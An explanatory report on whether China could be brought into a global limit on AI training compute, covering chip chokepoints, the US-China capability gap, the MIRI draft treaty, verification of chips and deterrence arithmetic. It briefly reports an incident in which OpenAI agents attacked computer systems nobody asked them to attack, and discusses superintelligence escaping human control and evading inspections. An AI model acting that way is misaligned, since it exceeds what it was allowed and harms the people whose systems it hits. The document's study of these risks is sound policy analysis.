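# Whether and how China could be brought into a global limit on AI computing power

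## Why limits on computing power depend on China

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Several companies are working towards it, and some researchers expect that the first such system would escape human control and could cause human extinction. They have drafted plans for governments to prevent superintelligence, or at least delay it. Most of the detailed plans limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute regime is a set of international rules, inspections and penalties that imposes such limits. The strongest AI developers outside the United States are Chinese, so a regime that did not restrict them would do little to prevent or delay superintelligence.

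### What compute is and how it adds up

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve the output. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it uses. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which are built for these calculations. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs up to 989 trillion FLOP per second at a numerical precision common in training. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed.

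Getting from chips to training is a multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data or for other chips. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second (10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4), so they reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly 253,000 seconds, or just under three days.

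*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China adopt that total, 10^24 FLOP, as a training cap, or ceiling on any single run. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The cap is low by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and, more speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would need about 40,000 years for a run of Grok 4's size. Ten thousand H100s would need four years, and 100,000 would need about five months.

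Because AI development needs so many chips, compute is easier to limit than the other ingredients of AI. A new training method can be shared in a paper or a conversation, and anyone who has a dataset can copy it. Chips, by contrast, are physical and expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost over $300 million. A cluster that large also draws around 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal explains that the plan targets hardware because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

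A cap on compute becomes less effective as AI methods improve, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would produce what took 10^24 at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

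### Who makes the chips

Limiting compute is also attractive because so few companies can supply it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Factories need lithography machines to print these designs onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost all of the world's advanced processors.

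The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The last step, packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates the type of packaging used for leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

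Each of these steps is a chokepoint, a stage of chipmaking that only a few firms or countries can perform. American, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms hold these chokepoints, so some planners hope to limit China's compute whether or not Beijing agrees. Koopmanschap and Barten think the same concentration would let inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, or in the worst case let governments halt production. Such controls would cover only new chips from known factories, not chips that China already owns, and they weaken as China builds its own supply chain around Huawei's Ascend chips.

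### How long a pause lasts without China

If the United States stopped training larger models and nobody else did, the pause would delay more advanced AI only until the best developer outside it caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might do so in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. They add that catching up is not the same as building superintelligence, since nobody knows how far the current frontier is from it. But they want a halt that could last decades, and both delays are far shorter than that.

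These estimates date from 2025, and newer measurements are mostly consistent with a six-month gap. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its comparison covers models up to December 2025.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, then finds when American models first reached a given ability. In May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight, even though the US government has a stake in the race,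 because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included tasks that are not public, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of about six months. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model that Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

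The gap between American and Chinese models can vary widely by task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered the release, but its headline was premature. A week later UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, tested K3 on 41 tasks that involve turning a software flaw into a working attack, a skill that matters more to governments than building web pages. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the tasks on average. These tests were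 preliminary, covered only one field and don't measure the gap in months.

By late November, news reports had begun to suggest that Chinese models might fall behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

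China's lag therefore depends partly on US policy, which complicates the coverage argument. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that a planner needs to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that derives from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. A US pause would give China less to draw on for the second part. The lag could then be longer than six months, though nobody has measured how much longer.

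Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead should be measured in compute rather than months. On this view, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and this advantage becomes more valuable as AI systems take over more of the research, because more chips then mean more researchers. The United States could therefore slow down and still move faster than China when it mattered. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also describes democracies as having a substantial lead in compute while Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on models. A lead in compute lasts only while China cannot get the chips, and Parrack treats failing export controls as one of the main objections to answer.

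How much the American lead helps depends on how long a slowdown would need to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks can keep up. A slowdown of months may well fit within the American lead. Lifland (2026), replying for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that bringing the risk very low would take many years and that the lead over China is far shorter. If Lifland is right about the years, a purely American limit would not be enough under any current estimate of the lead, because even the longest estimate would need to be several times longer.

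### What a plan has to assume

Any plan for a lasting compute regime needs five things to be true.

1. China is willing to join, or others can press it into joining. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither government worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.
2. The pressure lasts. Withholding chips works only while China cannot make enough good ones at home, and a threat works only while Beijing believes it.
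3. Inspectors can count China's chips. A regime needs a baseline inventory, the count of all AI chips in a country on the day it begins. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is roughly the 10,000-chip cluster in the example above, so a site just under that line could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within days.
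4. The terms stay acceptable over time. If methods keep improving, a fixed cap permits more capable models every year, so somebody has to keep lowering it. Each cut reopens the bargain, and a China that signed while it was behind may see less reason to sign again.
5. Third countries do not fill the gap. Scher and colleagues expect that Washington and Beijing together could bring in nearly everyone else. Their own estimate of a couple of years is what follows if they cannot.

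Plans differ in which of these they rely on most because they try to reach China by different routes. One route is a verified deal with the United States. Another is a supplier coalition, in which the countries that control the chokepoints decide together who receives chips and chipmaking tools. A government can also use export leverage, by offering or refusing to sell chips, or it can threaten sabotage and force.

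Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate, along the lines of either the AI Futures Project's Plan A or the MIRI draft, which Lifland calls Plan S. If Beijing seems set on racing regardless, the fallback is Plan B, in which the United States would develop AI as slowly as it can without losing and look for ways to slow China down. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues comes closest to a supplier coalition, with export controls on chips and factory equipment and caps on chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten list no measure in it for finding hidden chips. The best-known plan built on threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under this doctrine, states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by standing ready to sabotage it.

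| Plan | Route | What is supposed to hold China back |
|---|---|---|
| Plan S (the MIRI draft) | Verified deal | A shared training cap, with inspectors at chip sites |
| Plan A | Verified deal | A negotiated international slowdown |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal | Supplier coalition | Export controls and caps on chip production |
| American pacing, as Parrack defends it | Export leverage | Too few chips to overtake a slower United States |
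| Plan B | Export leverage or threats | Measures to slow China after talks fail |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Threats | Fear of sabotage |

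## A verified agreement between the United States and China

The most direct route is a treaty that China signs as an equal of the United States. Scher and colleagues have written the fullest draft of one, with articles and commentary modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They assume that neither government will trust the other's claims, so each would send its own inspectors and keep using its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which treaties traditionally call "national technical means".

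### What the MIRI draft offers China and asks of it

The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates inspections and updates the technical rules. In an emergency, the head of that agency could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

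This arrangement is very favorable to China. It would have the same vote as the United States over a technology in which it is behind, and no American-led majority could outvote it. In return, the United States would get a veto over any change China wanted. The arrangement weakens the regime, because either government could refuse to lower the cap as training methods improve. The Council also approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that a member suspects of violations. If the consensus rule covered those too, either country could block a visit to its own territory.

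The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

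The ban would stop Chinese companies from training models with as much computing power as they have already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. American companies would have to cut back much further, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft gives up the American lead in AI. China would get a guaranteed stop to a race that it is currently losing. But developers could keep running their existing models, the best of which are American. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second.

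For a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its training code, give supervised access to all of its data and estimate the FLOP it will use. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present in the laboratory, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices, but they could remember what they read. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Since American companies are ahead, Chinese inspectors would probably learn more than American ones, so this provision would be easier for China to accept than for the United States.

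Each country would also have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring. The threshold is so low because even a small cluster can do a large amount of computation if it runs long enough. Sixteen H100s, run efficiently at low numerical precision, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would need other means to find chips that a government deliberately left off the register.

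The most concrete benefit for China is in the trade rules. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, so Chinese companies could buy chips that American export controls now deny them. Each sale of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could continue to block it. Scher and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory might supply a country for many years after it left the agreement. Countries outside the agreement would generally get neither chips nor equipment.

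In exchange, China would have to open its chip industry to monitors, who would follow production from the memory and processor factories through packaging and assembly. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could limit how many chips are produced each year. This would be a large concession for a government that has spent years building a supply chain beyond American reach.

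The restrictions on research may be even harder to accept. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for inspectors to interview. They would also rely on whistleblowers. Beijing would have to let foreign officials question its best AI researchers and protect any who reported a secret state project.

Taiwan's status could have made the draft agreement unworkable, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues borrow a solution from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Taiwan has not joined that treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles and admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement would let inspectors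 into TSMC's factories without requiring Beijing to recognise Taiwan.

The draft proposes six stages, on the expectation that governments won't sign everything at once. The first stages consist of declarations and hotlines, and the draft argues that arms control has usually grown this way. China gives up very little in these early stages, but they also constrain nobody. The real concessions come later, when inspectors arrive and companies stop training. The draft provides for responding to violations first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and as a last resort by disrupting the forbidden project.

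### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once a cluster is registered, inspectors have to determine what it is computing. The agreement would ban training large new models but still allow most inference, which means running finished models. The same chips can do both, and neither government will want the other to see its users' data or its military work.

The simplest checks are physical. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras confirm that the registered chips are in place and that nobody has rewired them. Meters on the power supply, the cooling and the network show roughly what the chips are doing. With the training methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between groups of chips, so that the cluster can still serve users but cannot practically train a large model.

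A more exact method is to rerun some of the work. The operator keeps a record of every job, including the model, the inputs and the outputs. Inspectors repeat a small random sample of jobs and check whether the results match. If 1% of the declared jobs were false, and every false one failed the test when repeated, checking 300 random jobs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). To hide a large training run this way, a cheater would have to falsify well over 1% of the jobs.

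Rerunning jobs can't reveal work that the operator left out of its records, so inspectors also need a way to account for all of a chip's time. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in a system that permits only inference from approved models. Such checks could support a complete pause on training. The MIRI draft, however, allows monitored training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would also have to verify training, which Lui considers technically harder. A total ban on training might therefore be easier to verify than a partial one, although both countries would have to give up more.

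The last group of methods builds verification into the chip itself. A chip could report how its owner uses it, or stop working unless it receives regular permission. The draft also mentions that the Council could deactivate chips remotely if a country blocks verification. China and the United States would each have to accept hardware that could be switched off by a body in which the other holds a veto.

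Much of this technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they hadn't shortened that estimate because they knew of no significant progress. They hope that engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years if the chips had already been located. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chip and separate monitoring devices to interviews and whistleblowers. It warns that some of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) found only a small group of engineers working on equipment for data centres.

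Until better tools exist, the draft would require owners to turn off any cluster whose activity inspectors cannot determine, and inspectors would then check that it stays off. This crude method would work today, but it would be expensive for both countries, and more so for the United States, which has many more chips to idle. At sensitive sites, the draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, a concession that both armed forces would demand.

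### Less demanding proposals

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, proposes a much higher ceiling in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of running a model at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a three-hundredth of the training limit. A Chinese government could accept such a cap while giving up far less in the short term, and inspectors could concentrate on very large sites. However, there would be a greater risk that somebody builds a dangerous system without breaking any rule, particularly as training methods improve.

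Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, starting with outside evaluation of AI companies rather than a cap. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can verify the companies' safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Only the third step involves China, though the steps need not happen strictly in order.

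Amodei is considerably less conciliatory when he goes on to discuss China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He argues that those projects would run the same risk of losing control of their AI, and that if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily. Amodei therefore wants Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He also calls for tougher action against chip smugglers and against Chinese developers who use data centres abroad over the internet.

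China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as further evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained more specifically that Amodei concedes the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. That is a fair description of the essay, though Amodei would reply that no slowdown is feasible without the lead.

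In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still supported coordinating with China on safety without relaxing export controls, and called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also holds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. In December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it included a verifiable freeze in China. This is consistent with Amodei's earlier rejection of a halt if Amodei thinks that nobody can meet the condition yet.

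Amodei's plan differs from the MIRI draft mainly in the order of steps. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, would give China an equal vote and access to chips as part of the agreement that stops the race. Under Amodei's plan, China stays short of chips while the democracies organise themselves and negotiate with it. A Chinese refusal would do less damage to Amodei's plan, but the plan also gives China less reason to accept.

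### When it pays to comply

Inspections don't have to be perfect. They have to make cheating a bad bet, and a little algebra shows how good they need to be. Suppose that a government is considering a secret project. If the project succeeds unnoticed, the government gains G. If others catch it in time, the government loses L, through sanctions, lost trade or a rival that restarts its own programme. With a probability p of detection, the expected value of cheating is

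(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, and compliance pays, when

p > G / (G + L)

If a country would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need a better than 90% chance.

p depends heavily on how long a cheater has to stay hidden. At 40% utilisation, a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. It would need about eight years to reach 10^26, which is still below the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Suppose that spies, inspectors and informers together have a 25% chance of finding the site each year. Their chance of finding it would be about 2% over one month and 90% over eight years. Inspectors are therefore much better placed to prevent a years-long attempt to build superintelligence than a quick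 violation of the cap, though better training methods would reduce this advantage by shortening the attempt.

A cheater will also choose the route where detection is least likely, so the p in the formula is the chance of detection on that route. Frequent reruns may give inspectors a 95% chance of catching fraud in a registered data centre, but that figure is irrelevant if the government can put its project in an unregistered one.

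The formula looks worst for the regime if superintelligence is a weapon that its owner controls. If the first country to build it can dominate all the others, G is far larger than any loss an ordinary sanction could impose. If G were 99 times the loss, inspectors would need a 99% chance of detection. Amodei's warning about military domination is an argument of this kind, and a Chinese strategist could make the same argument about the United States.

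Fear of the technology itself changes the calculation. Let B be the benefit of a superintelligence that stays under control, q the probability that it escapes control and destroys its builder along with everyone else, and D the cost of that. The gain from successful cheating becomes

G = (1 − q) × B − q × D

If B is nine times L and D is 50 times L, a government that sees no danger (q = 0) complies only when the chance of detection is at least 90%. One that puts the danger at 10% has a G of 3.1 L and complies only when the chance is at least about 76%. Once q passes roughly 15%, G turns negative, and the government has no reason to cheat even with no chance of detection. The numbers are arbitrary, and a leader who cares little about D would need a higher q to reach that point, but the example shows how strongly the verification a treaty needs depends on what the parties believe.

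Bauschard finds the two views of AI in Amodei's essay. Amodei writes that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but when he discusses China, he seems to treat the same systems as obedient tools of the state that owns them. One can hold both views, since control might fail or succeed, and Amodei does mention both outcomes for China. But the two views change G in opposite directions, so a government's decision depends on which it takes more seriously.

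Fear of superintelligence discourages cheating only if both sides share it. A Chinese leader who believes that the Americans will build superintelligence anyway gains no safety by abstaining, because an American system would cause the catastrophe instead. The danger is then no longer a reason to comply, and the hope of building it first is still a reason to cheat. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence can come from inspections or from knowing that the other government is frightened too. With today's inspections, much of it would have to come from shared fear, which is why Scher and colleagues make their plan depend on a change of mind among world leaders.

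If only one government were frightened, it could try to buy the other's agreement with chips, trade or money. The other might sign, but it would still have a large G (the gain from cheating) and so a strong motive to cheat. Continuing payments would help more than a single one, because a country caught cheating would lose them. If such payments raised L (the loss from being caught) from 1 to 9 while G stayed at 9, the required chance of detection would fall from 90% to 50%. Access to AI chips under the MIRI draft works this way as long as China needs foreign chips.

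### Whether both governments could change their minds

Opinions about AI risk have already moved quickly in the United States. Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, thought a pause made little sense in 2023, but within a few months in 2026 he came to call for slower progress. One cause was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident helped change his mind even though it hurt no one and did little economic damage, and a worse one might persuade a president to support slowing down.

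In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. An October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's autumn meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Both measures resemble the first of MIRI's six stages.

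They are weak evidence of the change that the later stages need. In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An official can want a hotline for accidents and still want to win the race, just as Cold War leaders installed a hotline and kept building missiles. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump rejects calls to slow down and treats AI as a contest with China. Garekar considers global cooperation unlikely before major incidents occur. Even those could push governments away from cooperation if each concluded that it needed stronger AI to defend itself.

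Beijing has another reason to doubt warnings about AI, because most of the loudest come from American companies that compete with Chinese ones. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run *Global Times* that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). A foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the same debate by warning against "fear-mongering". A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these remarks are better evidence of China's public position than of what its leaders privately believe. They do suggest that an essay that alarms Washington may only make Beijing more suspicious, especially if it also calls for tighter export controls. Chinese leaders would probably give more weight to warnings from their own scientists, or to an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

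Some of the preparation can go ahead even if neither government changes its mind. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published jointly in November, draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could verify each other's AI commitments. IFP recommends that Washington use its official dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures now. Secure on-chip mechanisms would take years to develop, so if a serious accident frightened both governments tomorrow, they would have to negotiate an agreement around the tools that already exist, mainly inspectors, cameras and the off switch.

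## China's stated positions compared with a compute limit

None of China's main policy documents on AI proposes a limit on compute. Since 2023 the government has published a set of global principles, an action plan, a technical framework for its own regulators and a new five-year plan, and it has founded an international organisation. These documents show which parts of a compute regime Chinese negotiators could present as consistent with existing policy, and which would require them to reverse a public position. They don't show what the government would concede in private, and most of them predate the 2026 American debate about slowing AI development.

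### What the documents commit China to

President Xi Jinping announced the oldest of these positions, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in October 2023, the same week Washington tightened its export controls on AI chips. In it, China holds that every country, whatever its size or political system, has the same right to develop and use AI. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and opposes disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls. It also wants AI to remain under human control at all times, and supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

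Those four themes (equal rights, the central role of the UN, opposition to technology blockades, and human control) recur in most of what China has published on AI since. They are weak commitments because the Initiative sets no thresholds, deadlines or reporting duties. It favours a gradual approach with decisions by consensus, so a country could delay a strict rule it disliked.

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, mainly about equal access to AI, with American support. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) mostly concerns help for developing countries that want to build and use AI. One paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that American measures did not foster such an environment, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese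 resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution leaves out military AI, but a compute regime would have to cover it because the same chips can train civilian and military models.

China moved further from a compute limit in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *Action Plan* has 13 points, and the fourth calls for building data centres and "intelligent computing power" faster around the world. The tenth is on safety and covers risk assessment, testing, emergency response and sharing information about threats. The English text includes the word "controllability" but doesn't mention loss of control or human control.

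At the same conference China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which now exists. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. None of the founders named in these accounts controls a chokepoint in chipmaking. Seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

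WAICO's stated purpose is cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The list does not include inspection. The day after the signing, Chinese ministries issued a plan for AI cooperation that covers more inclusive computing services, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The consultancy Trivium China, in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), calls that plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". WAICO might one day host talks on safety tests or warnings, but as an agency that spreads access to compute, it would need a very different mandate to restrict that access.

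China's most detailed treatment of AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which was written largely for domestic use. It was released in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly 30 risks in it, including terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction and people losing control of advanced systems. The framework recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers install "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 safety measures for developers, providers and users, such as being able to restore an earlier version of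 a model.

The framework is not binding, but parts of it could become so. Four months after the first version came out in 2024, the same standards committee published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, so the early success of labelling is weak evidence of how quickly rules on loss of control would follow. The framework grades a system's risk by its level of intelligence, its application and the scale of its use, but not by its training compute. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

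The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 matters more for what ministries and companies will build. It calls for high-performance AI chips, extraordinary efforts to make breakthroughs in integrated circuits, and feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. It also encourages research into routes to general AI. Its safety measures include algorithm registration, security assessments, and a system of early warning and emergency response. None of the plan's 20 headline targets concerns compute, so a cap on training compute wouldn't break a numerical promise, but it would reverse the direction of the policy.

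In a July 2026 speech that addressed both safety and development, Xi asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist, identifies this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a danger specific to AI (*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, a forum hosted at Stanford). However, Xi's four main points began with openness and innovation, and in his point about safety he also warned against "overstretching the national security concept".

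### The parts of a compute regime, one by one

The MIRI draft contains most of the provisions that a strict compute regime would need. None of them has clear support in the Chinese texts, which directly oppose one.

| Provision | China's stated position | Closest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Unaddressed | Xi wants AI "always under human control"; the 2025 Action Plan calls for faster construction of computing power |
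| Declared chip inventory | Unaddressed | The 2023 Initiative favours AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", without mentioning chips |
| Foreign inspectors | Unaddressed | The 2025 Action Plan favours "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" and "respecting national sovereignty" |
| Denial of chips to non-members | Opposed | The 2023 Initiative rejects "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" |
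| Force against violators | Unaddressed | The UN resolution requires respect for the UN Charter, in a passage on cooperation |

A training cap conflicts less with China's principles than its build-up of computing power suggests. China's call for equal rights to develop AI could mean that every country may train models up to the same limit. Beijing could present such a cap as ending an unfair American advantage, although Chinese diplomats would find it much harder to defend if it left the United States with the best models already trained.

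The larger obstacle is what Chinese officials mean by control. Xi's measures are laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the framework adds an off switch. Nearly all of these assume that the system already exists and that people can still stop it. The argument for a training cap is that a superintelligence could escape or disable such measures, so the only safe time to act is before training. A government can take these safeguards very seriously without accepting that argument. To accept it, Chinese leaders would have to conclude that their preferred safeguards might fail.

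China's five-year plan already includes a national platform to monitor and schedule computing power, which is supposed to match supply with demand. The platform could also give Beijing a partial register of large civilian clusters, which would be a starting point for declaring a chip inventory. The register would not necessarily include military sites or chips that companies prefer to hide, and the plan includes no commitment to show the data to foreigners.

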